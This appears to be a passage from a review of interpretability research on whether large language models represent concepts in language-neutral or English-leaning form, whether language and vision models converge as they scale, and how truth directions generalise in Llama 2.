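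Finally, the researchers could teach each model new facts in one language and test it in the others, as Guo and colleagues did, with a score that corrects for how much each model learned. This would show whether models with more shared features transfer more knowledge between languages, which researchers have mostly assumed in existing studies.

The experiment is feasible at moderate sizes. Training models at five widths and two depths, with three random starts for each combination, would take 30 runs, compared with 774 in *ATLAS*. The experiment might still miss an effect that appears only in very large models. Testing at the scale of commercial systems would require the companies that build them to compare their own models or release several sizes trained on the same text.

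## Is the shared representation neutral or English?

Larger models may share more features across languages, but a higher overlap score alone doesn't show whether those features represent language-neutral concepts or English-like ones.

### What each view predicts

Suppose a model reads the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and a researcher replaces its internal state for one of these words with the average of all five. If the model stores the concept separately for each language, the average is a mixture unlike anything the model has learned, and its answers should get worse. If the model stores a language-neutral concept, the five states differ only in language, so averaging should keep the concept and may make it clearer.

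The averaging test can count against separate storage, but it can't distinguish an English concept from a neutral one. Averaging states from five other languages should harm a model that works in English only if each state still has the form of its own language when the researcher averages them. If the model has already converted all five words into something like the English "book", the five states are nearly the same, and so is their average. Other tests can distinguish these two possibilities, at least in principle.

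| Test | Separate concept for each language | English-like concept | Neutral concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the concept over several languages | Harm | No harm, perhaps help | No harm, perhaps help |
| Insert the concept from an English or a Chinese prompt | Each works best in its own language | English works best everywhere | Both work about equally well |
| Train the model with little or no English | No shared middle layers | Shared middle layers lean towards another language or disappear | Shared middle layers remain |

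The logit lens can't settle whether the shared representation is neutral or English, because it can only map a state to words, and every word belongs to some language. A neutral concept will therefore look English if the English word is nearest. The lens also exaggerates small differences, so a state that leans modestly towards English can look almost entirely English. If a state scores 10 for an English word and 7 for its Chinese translation, the lens gives the English word a probability *e*³, or about 20, times as high.

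Activation patching avoids this problem by running the state through the rest of the model. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) chose it partly because the lens depends on a measure of similarity between states and word vectors.

### Changing the word without changing the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) expanded that study in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, prompts with five translated words followed by a sixth word without its translation. One prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German "Buch" ("book"), and another for the Chinese translation of the French "citron" ("lemon"). They copied the output of a single layer at the final quotation mark from the Italian prompt into the Chinese one, then let the model finish.

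They used 200 pairs of prompts. To score an answer, they took all the words for a concept in a given language from a multilingual dictionary and added up the probabilities of the words' first tokens.

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the first twelve layers, the copied state makes no difference, even when it comes from a prompt with randomly chosen words and languages. The quotation mark therefore seems only to show where the answer goes. From layer 12, the state carries the instruction to answer in Italian, but the model still gets the word from the French prompt. From about layer 17, the state carries the word as well.

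To change the concept but keep the language, Dumas and colleagues copied states at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onward. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". Starting later had no such effect, because information about the original word had already moved to the final token.

These results show that language and concept can change separately, but they don't prove that the concept is the same in every language. The model might have a German-specific representation of "book" and a separate procedure for turning German words into Chinese ones. With ten languages, that would take 90 procedures, one for each ordered pair, whereas shared concepts would take only ten, one for each output language.

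The averaging test separates these two possibilities. Dumas and colleagues averaged the model's states for the same concept across five prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and whose output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They then inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the right Chinese word stayed high when the insertion started at any layer up to 15, and it was higher than with a state from one language. They plot this gain but don't state its size.

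If each state is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *lᵢ*, the average over *k* languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c+l_i) \;=\; c+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} l_i$$

Averaging across languages leaves the concept part, *c*, at its full length. If the language parts are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the average of *k* of them is 1/√*k* as long as each one, or about 45% for five languages, so the concept stands out more. The same calculation holds if *c* is an English-like state, so the result is consistent with both a neutral and an English-like shared representation.

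The gain seems to come from mixing languages. When the researchers averaged five prompts with different example words but the same pair of languages, the probability did not rise. They suggest that averaging across languages works like a majority vote, which helps when the model misreads the word in one language. However, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, which may have made the task easier. Dumas and colleagues also ran the test with other languages.

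They also inserted averaged concept states into prompts that ask for a definition. Llama 2's definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. It therefore used these states to write whole sentences about a concept as well as to translate it.

The choice of words limits what these experiments can show. The concepts came from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, so they all have simple English names. Words like "book" and "lemon" are the least likely to show whether the model divides up the world as English does. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple concepts and none like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

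### English as Haiku's default

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku use genuinely multilingual features, but that English has a privileged place when those features produce words.

When Haiku gives the opposite of "small", its multilingual features for saying "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents. French and Chinese answers rely more on features that promote a word in a specific language.

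The model also tracks English differently. The French and Chinese quotation-mark features directly activate features for the answer in their own language, but the English ones have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English. They mainly suppress features that would make the model answer in another language. One of them most strongly suppresses a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages and makes it less likely in others, especially English. English is therefore closer to Haiku's default than French or Chinese is.

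This lean toward English affects the step from concept to word, so the concepts in the middle layers could still be neutral. The evidence for the double suppression comes from the attribution graph for an English prompt, so it is weaker than the evidence from the swaps, in which the researchers changed the features and observed the answer.

### An English default before the content

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer traced language and content through whole sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time.

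An improvement could come from the content of the sentence or from a general signal, such as "answer in English". To distinguish these, the researchers also inserted states that could not contain the sentence, such as the state from a different sentence or the average over all successful runs. Their main model was the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B.

At layer 16, all the inserted states switched the output to English about equally well. The researchers scored each translation against the English reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Copying the state raised the score by about 8 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 points at layer 16, whether the state came from the right sentence or the wrong one. So the state at layer 16 supplied a signal for English and hardly any information about the sentence.

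The content of the inserted state began to matter one layer later. In a reading test with four possible answers, inserting the state from a successful run on the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Inserting a state from a different question gave about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Copying a preference for a language other than English worked less often than copying one for English, and mostly only at layers 22 to 24. It changed the language of 44% of the outputs when the choice was between Khmer and Chinese, but only 8% when it was between Ukrainian and Russian, compared with 68% to 94% for English. The order across layers is therefore an English default, then the content, then the language the model actually uses.

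The order was the same in two other models.

| Layer at which the copied state takes effect | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 (47% of depth) | 13 (41%) | 18 (56%) |
| Content | 17 (50%) | 14 (44%) | 19 (59%) |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 (71%) | 24 (75%) | 28 (88%) |

In Llama, the first two stages are less distinct. The switch to English happens gradually over several layers, and the right sentence already helps slightly when it is complete.

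The late choice of language seems to conflict with Dumas and colleagues, who could switch Llama 2 to Italian before the concept arrived. But they scored the first token of a one-word answer, while Qian and Scherrer had the model write whole sentences. Qian and Scherrer also changed only one position in the prompt, so the model could still attend to the name of the original language as it wrote. This may have weakened a switch to Swedish more than a switch to English. The Italian result suggests that English isn't the only language that can take effect early. Dumas and colleagues also note that parallel work on recalling facts found that the concept came before the language, so the order may depend on the task.

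Qian and Scherrer also examined Gemma's states with sparse autoencoders of up to 262,000 features, and their results suggest that such dictionaries can miss part of an English lean. At layers 15 and 16, the 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the direction that switches the output to English, compared with about 80% at layer 13. Changing features they had checked by hand did not make the model answer in English more often than before, and it did so in at most 5% of cases. Copying the whole state produced English in 76% to 97% of cases.

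Counting features could therefore make a middle layer look neutral even when it carries a strong English signal. This may be a weakness of these particular dictionaries, since swapping early language features did change the language of Haiku's answers. But the overlap scores for Haiku and the 18-layer model also depend on dictionaries, so they wouldn't reflect an English signal that the dictionaries failed to capture.

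### Models that learned from Japanese

If the lean towards English comes from the training data, a model trained mostly on another language should lean towards that language. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers.

| Model | Training text | Language the logit lens shows in the middle layers on Japanese tasks |
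|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens, 89.7% English and 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 100 billion more tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

The researchers used 166 words that are written differently in Chinese and Japanese, so that a reading could not count as both languages. English was almost absent from the middle layers of LLM-jp on the Japanese repetition and fill-in tasks.

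Swallow is the more surprising case. Japanese appears in its middle layers, although the figures in the table add up to only about 4% Japanese in its total training text. The extra training came last and was almost entirely Japanese, which may matter more than the overall proportion.

Zhong and colleagues then gave the models tasks in Chinese and French, languages that made up little or none of the two Japanese-oriented models' training text. In LLM-jp, Japanese was more likely than English in the middle layers when the answer was in Chinese, and English was more likely when the answer was in French. The model seems to favour whichever of its main languages is closer to the output language.

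*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to models for Chinese, French and Arabic. English models trained further on another language still mostly showed English, with some of the new language. Models trained from scratch on a mixture of English and another language mainly showed the other language. A French model was an exception, possibly because some of the English test words are also French words.

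They also found that the leading language can change twice within one translation. In LLM-jp's middle layers, the leading language is first the main language closer to the input language, then the one closer to the output language, and finally the output language itself. A translation from French to Chinese may therefore look English, then Japanese, then Chinese. A single pivot language can't explain this, but a concept combined with a changing language signal can. Summaries of other work are consistent with this explanation. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* describes one process that maintains the answer's language and another that represents its meaning.

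For 30 pairs of English and Japanese words, the 2024 study also calculated the average difference between Swallow's states at layers 26 and 40. Adding this difference to a state at layer 26 changed the leading words from English to Japanese. The study gives an example of this switch but doesn't report how often the method works. The largest changes were in a few of the state's 5,120 dimensions, which suggests that much of the state stays the same when the language changes.

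### When the lean changes the answer

If English words are only the nearest labels for neutral concepts, the lens should show the English word for the right answer. But when Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan, the middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when the school year starts in the United States. The correct answer, April, appeared only in the later layers. In Swallow, "nine" appeared at one layer, and in LLM-jp it never appeared.

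The 2025 study used 49 questions about "our country" without naming it. Asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 answered "English", while the two Japanese-oriented models answered "Japanese". Across the Japanese questions, Llama 2 favoured the answer for the United States from its middle layers until near the final layer, while the Japanese-oriented models began to favour the Japanese answer in earlier layers.

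This is the best evidence here that a lean toward English can affect content as well as labels, but it doesn't show that the concepts themselves are English. Llama 2 was trained on far more text about American schools than Japanese ones, so "September" may be the more common answer in its training data, which the model corrects once it takes account of the country. A model with neutral concepts could make the same mistake if most of its training data came from American sources. Most of these readings also come from the logit lens, and nobody changed the middle layers to test whether the early "September" influenced the answer.

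### Does size change the lean?

These results best fit the view of Wendler and colleagues that languages share concepts, but that these concepts lie closer to the main training language. The steering advantage that Schut and colleagues found for English also fits this view. Llama 2 can use a concept averaged over five languages, so it probably doesn't store common concepts separately for each language. A shared middle doesn't require English either, because LLM-jp leans towards Japanese, and the model trained without English in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* still shared features in its middle layers.

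The same model can have both English-like activity and language-neutral components. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* reports that models gradually develop a small core of parameters that is not specific to any language, although their internal activity often resembles English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that the predictions inside reasoning models develop in much the same way in every language, broadly matching the pattern for English.

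None of this evidence shows that the lean toward English grows or shrinks with model size. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging helped in Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters, in three other models with 7 or 8 billion, and in the more multilingual Aya 23 8B. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model they studied, showed the same pattern in the definition test. So a model doesn't have to be very large to share simple concepts in a neutral or English-like form, but the researchers did not compare how much averaging helped at each size.

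The other studies are no more informative on this point. The three models in the 2024 Japanese study are the same size by design. Qian and Scherrer's models differ in size, but they come from three different developers, and the depth at which English takes effect doesn't rise or fall with size. Lindsey and colleagues describe the stronger connections to English words only in Haiku, not in the smaller model. Lim and colleagues measured the decline in English in larger models with the logit lens, which can't distinguish a more neutral concept from a stronger signal for the output language.

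Dumas and colleagues' method could test this directly without a dictionary. Researchers could take a model's representation of the same concept from an English prompt and a Chinese one, insert each into the same translation between two other languages, and compare how well they work. If these representations become more neutral as models grow, the English version's advantage should shrink from the smallest to the largest model in a family. The same should happen if larger models only become better at converting other languages into English-like states, so researchers would also need to vary the main training language.

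## Do language and vision models grow alike as they scale?

The studies discussed so far test whether one model reuses its own features for different languages, or for text and pictures. Other research compares separate models to test whether, as they grow, a network trained only on text and one trained only on pictures come to represent the world in the same way.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that language and vision models do grow more alike as they scale, and that neural networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either learns to represent that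 world.

This claim is about the similarity between two models, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to text and pictures within one model. Neither finding implies the other. A model trained on both text and pictures could learn a shared feature because captions and pictures appeared together in its data, even if separately trained models never converge. A text model and a vision model could also group the same things without having any feature that responds to both text and pictures, since a text model cannot take a picture as input.

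### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why models might grow more alike as they scale. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that perform more tasks have fewer to choose from. Second, larger models can compute more functions. If one representation is best for the usual training objectives, large models of different designs should all get close to it, while small ones fall short of it in different ways. Third, deep networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data. The researchers suppose that this tendency grows with size, which would keep a very large model from using its extra capacity for a complicated and unique solution.

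Only the second and third reasons concern size itself. The second seems to conflict with the compression hypothesis, which says that models share features because they are short of parameters. Both can be true, because the compression hypothesis is about reuse within one model and the second reason is about agreement between two.

They also prove convergence for an idealized case. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best possible solution gives observations *a* and *b* the similarity

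$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where *P(a,b)* is the probability that they occur together and *c* is a constant. If dogs and collars turn up together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 8 plus the constant. Because pictures and captions match events one to one, the probabilities are the same for both, and so are the similarities.

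Real captions leave things out, and real language models are trained on a different objective, predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues accept that images and text carry different information. For example, no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect agreement between models to rise only as far as the shared information allows.

The idea seems to work on real data for colour. Arranging colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs gave a layout roughly like human perception of colour, and so did arranging them by how similar a language model's states for the colour words are.

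### Ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models had been trained in different ways, such as classifying pictures, filling in hidden parts of them or, in the case of CLIP, matching them to captions. Huh and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour agreement, which is the share of the ten pictures closest to a given picture in the vision model whose captions are also among the ten closest to its caption in the language model. They reported the score for the pair of layers that agreed most.

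Agreement with the vision models rose almost linearly with how well the language models predicted text. It was also higher for better vision models. However, the highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Their chart orders the language models by how well they predict text, not by their number of parameters. Larger models within a family usually predict text better, but the result is at least as much about capability as about size.

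### Scores corrected for width and depth

Width and depth can inflate such scores, so Gröger and colleagues applied their correction for both to 204 pairs of language and vision models on the same 1,024 pictures. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
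| Procrustes distance | How well one model's states fit onto the other's after a rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour agreement | Which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Much of the apparent growth in overall similarity therefore came from width and depth, while the growth in neighbour agreement was real. Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA in their early tests, which is one reason they compared neighbours.

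A version of CKA that gives most weight to nearby items showed no agreement after the correction. So the models matched in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. In a similar test with video, agreement rose with the capability of the language model only for the two largest video models. A weak model of either kind seems to limit the score, however good the other is.

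### Fifteen million pictures

Comparing ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures is a loose test of whether two models agree, because the set may include only a few vehicles similar to a given sports car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. Among millions of pictures, a vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose, so the two no longer match even though both are sensible.

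For the vision model DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes had the same nearest caption about 60% of the time, whether the search covered a thousand items or a million, so the measure does not fall for every pair of models as the set grows.

The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, because chance agreement also falls, from about 0.01 to less than one in a million. But Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they counted the closest 1% of the collection instead of the closest ten items, the score hardly changed as the collection grew. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but differ on the finer distinctions within them.

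The neighbour agreement that survived the correction for width and depth was also coarse, because the ten nearest items out of 1,024 are about the closest 1%. Among a million pictures, more capable language models still agreed noticeably more with DINOv2 about the closest 1%, but no longer about the ten nearest items.

Poor captions are not the main reason the scores fall as the collection of pictures grows. The researchers had a Gemini model write new descriptions of about 500 words for the million pictures, which raised the scores but did not stop the fall. They also tried captions of different lengths on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They then compared how two models rank the distances between all pairs of pictures. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was only 51% to 58% of that between two vision models.

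Scores also fell when Koepke and colleagues gave each picture several captions, or each caption several pictures. They attribute the drop to the measure, which depends on how many captions each picture has as well as on what the models have learned, so this test is less informative about the models.

### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. They tested 55 language models and selected those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest in the 2024 study, on at least one benchmark. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing the average would have. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the line kept some predictive value.

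The captions in the original set may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with the newer vision model DINOv3 on several sets of captioned pictures. The table gives the correlation between neighbour agreement and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Captions | Correlation | p-value |
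|---|---|---|
| Short, written by a model (CC3M) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia (WIT) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Long and detailed, written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| The same DOCCI captions, cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

Cutting the captions to a tenth of their length hardly weakened the correlation, so their quality seems to matter more. This only partly answers the criticism, because the 21 models include old ones such as BLOOMZ, and a correlation across the whole range can be high even if the newest models have stopped improving. Koepke and colleagues looked at the newest models separately.

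Agreement on the DOCCI pictures rose with accuracy on school science questions (a correlation of 0.73) but was not significantly related to accuracy on mathematics problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that science and general knowledge draw on facts about the world that pictures also contain.

Their comparisons help in judging whether a score like 0.16 is high. With good captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, while two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. CLIP's picture and text encoders, which were trained to match each other, scored lower than the separately trained pairs. A score well below 1 can therefore still reflect a lot of agreement.

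On the Wikipedia captions, agreement was strongest in the later layers, though never in the last one. About 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the agreement, while the language models have between 1,536 and 5,120. So what a language model shares with a vision model may take up only a small part of its internal state.

### Which pictures belong together, and how far apart

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbourhoods by which items are close, but compared the whole collection by distances. Their results could therefore mean that models agree locally but not globally, or that models agree on which items are related but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces measures to separate these possibilities.

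To compare relations across the whole collection, they connected all *n* items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, once for each model. Each tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the proportion that the two trees share:

$$S(X,Y) = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

After correction for width and depth, this score generally rose with model size across 204 pairs of the same kind, much as neighbour agreement did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

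However, much of the tree reflects local structure. The shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The two scores would therefore be related even if only close neighbours matched across the models.

The researchers then brought in distance. They kept the same links and neighbours but gave each shared one the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

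where *d* is the rescaled distance in each model and a smaller *τ* means a stricter test. The second column of the table shows what this does to a shared pair whose distances differ by 10%.

| *τ* | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

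The scores had to fall, because the weights can only reduce them. More importantly, the scores rose less with model size as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. Agreement about which pictures belong together increases with model size, but the increase is much less clear for agreement about how similar the pictures are. The pattern was the same for video.

### Differences that come from the data

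Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that some of the disagreement between language and vision models will remain at any size, because pictures and captions carry different information. In one example, a vision model gives two city photographs a similarity of 0.96, but a text model gives their captions only 0.44. One caption describes red double-decker buses, and the other describes an old building with a spire at night. In another example, two captions about a small bird on a branch have a similarity of 0.97, but the photographs have a similarity of −0.06.

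They also ask when a linear map could translate one model's vectors for concepts, *vᵢ*, exactly into another's, *wᵢ*. This is possible only if every weighted sum of concepts that cancels out in the first model also cancels out in the second:

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

If the vector for "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first model, the same must hold in the second. The researchers tested 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK." For the vision models, they represented each concept by the average over several pictures. The text models placed the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, while the vision models did so less than 45% of the time.

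This difference is real, but the test suits text models better because countries and abstract ideas are hard to photograph. Analogies also hold only roughly in any model, so we can't use the condition for an exact map to judge how good an approximate one could be.

Gideoni and colleagues also measured how much the similarities between items differ from one model to another. The difference was about three times as large between a vision model and a text model as between two models of the same kind, but the models of the same kind were different sizes of one design. On the same scale, the vision model DINOv3 differed from CLIP's vision model by 10.9 and from the text model by 3.3. The measure evidently reflects differences in training as well as differences between pictures and text.

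The data plausibly sets a limit, and Huh and colleagues expected one too. These comparisons at a few model sizes can't show whether current models are close to it.

### A small text encoder that beats large language models

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, also think that the training data limits agreement, but argue that a different training method can remove much of the problem. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give similar representations to two inputs that the researcher has declared to be views of the same thing. Another part of the training objective stops the model from giving every input the same representation.

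They prove that, under ideal conditions, JEPAs trained separately on pictures and on text learn the same representation except for a rotation:

$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m\,h(z)$$

Here *z* is a state of the world, *gₘ(z)* is the picture or text that shows it, and *h* is a representation shared by all the models. Each kind of input has its own rotation *Qₘ*. The proof assumes that the training pairs connect the same states of the world for both kinds of input, that no two states produce the same picture or text, that training finds the best solution, and that this solution is unique apart from rotation. The theorem does not require a model to be large.

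The choice of pairs matters because two people's descriptions of one scene have little in common except the scene, while two fragments of one description also share its wording, which has no counterpart in a picture. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction has the same weakness, because a passage and its continuation share an author and a style.

To test this, they trained the same 33-million-parameter text encoder on the same texts in three ways, then measured each version's neighbour agreement with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures.

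| Training method | Texts about 2.16 million pictures | Texts about 50 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of descriptions of one picture | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| Pairs of fragments of one description | 0.053 | 0.063 |

Changing the training pairs affected the score more than using texts from 23 times as many pictures. An encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of descriptions of 940 million pictures, scored 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times as large, scored 0.154. The Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 0.125 and 0.118, so the 72-billion-parameter model scored less than a quarter higher than the 3-billion-parameter model, despite being 24 times as large.

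The small encoder had some indirect help from vision, because an image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each picture and the training grouped the texts by picture. This can't fully explain the differences in the table, since the next-token model read the same texts. In an earlier test on Flickr photographs, next-token training on pairs of captions of the same picture hardly changed that model's score, from 0.042 to 0.043. But the encoder's lead over Qwen comes from suitable data as well as the training method, since the encoder learned from descriptions of pictures and Qwen learned from general text. The comparison again uses ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so it measures coarse agreement.

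### What size predicts on its own

None of these studies varies model size alone. Most rank language models by ability, and larger models have usually been trained on more text. The test data matter too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that capacity alone is unlikely to explain alignment, because a representation depends on both the model and the data a researcher gives it.

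Within a family, the larger of two language models will probably match a good vision model somewhat better on which of a thousand pictures are broadly alike. Its size doesn't tell us whether it also matches better on the distances between pictures or on fine distinctions among millions of them. Size is also a poor guide across families, where the training method and data can matter more than a difference of several hundred times in parameters. Results for the newest models conflict, so extending the trend to larger models would be a guess.

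These results are weak evidence about whether a single model shares more features between text and pictures as it grows. Gideoni and colleagues studied vision-language models, which connect a vision model to a language model and are trained on captioned pictures. These models failed to recognize concepts that both parts had already learned if the concepts were missing from the captioned pictures. Models whose parts had more similar representations failed less often, so similarity between separate models does seem to help. But a feature that responds to both text and images, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, may depend more on training with the two together than on the size of the model.

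## What studies of small models miss, and what carries over

Researchers do much of their interpretability work on small open models, which take little compute to run and allow any intervention. If larger models have more abstract and more widely shared features, this work could mislead researchers in three ways. A small model may lack an abstract feature that a larger one has. Researchers may find a feature that covers one language or one kind of sentence and mistake it for the general mechanism. They may test an intervention in one language, usually English, and assume it works the same way in others.

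### True and false statements in Llama 2

Truth is a useful example of an abstract feature because true statements need not share any words or subject. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each statement, usually at the full stop, and plotted these states along the two directions in which they varied most.

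The number comparisons show the clearest change with size.

| Parameters | How the states for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" are arranged |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | In clusters that follow surface properties, such as whether the statement contains "eighty" |
| 13 billion | True and false separate, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" |
| 70 billion | True and false separate in the same direction for both |

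The result for the 13-billion-parameter model makes sense if the model mainly represents whether the first number is larger. The first number is larger in true "larger" statements and in false "smaller" ones, so the true statements of the two kinds end up on opposite sides. A researcher who studied only this model, using only "larger" statements, would find what looked like a truth direction, but it would classify "smaller" statements backwards.

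A similar change happens across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separate in one direction, and their negations separate in the opposite direction. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and eventually line up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models develop more general abstractions as they grow, and perhaps also from layer to layer within one model.

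The plots show only two directions, so the 7-billion model could have a truth direction that accounts for less of the variation. The researchers therefore also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the internal state. Their simplest probe uses the difference between the average state for true statements and the average for false ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

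Probes trained on one or two kinds of statement and tested on the others generalized better in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons, including both "larger" and "smaller" statements, classified the statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, Marks notes that a probe may look accurate by relying only on the surface properties a small model represents. Doing well on the topic it was trained on is therefore little evidence that a probe has found a truth feature, so it needs to be tested on other topics too.

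### Changing what the model treats as true

The researchers then added *θ* to the states of false statements about Spanish words and asked the model whether each statement was true. Let *D* be the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Their measure of the effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{changed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A score of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. They also subtracted *θ* from the states of true statements and scored this the same way. They ran these tests only on the two larger models.

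| Statements used to find the direction | 13 billion: false to true | 13 billion: true to false | 70 billion: false to true | 70 billion: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, not about facts | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

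The direction from both kinds of number comparison works much better in the 70-billion-parameter model, as one would expect if its truth feature is more general. But the directions from cities work about as well or better in the smaller model, so the causal evidence doesn't show a steady gain with size. The last row is also a reason for caution, because a direction that separates likely from unlikely text changed many answers even though it classifies truth poorly on several of the other topics. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

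They also acknowledge that their statements are too simple to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", and that they tested only one family of models, in which the larger models also have more layers.

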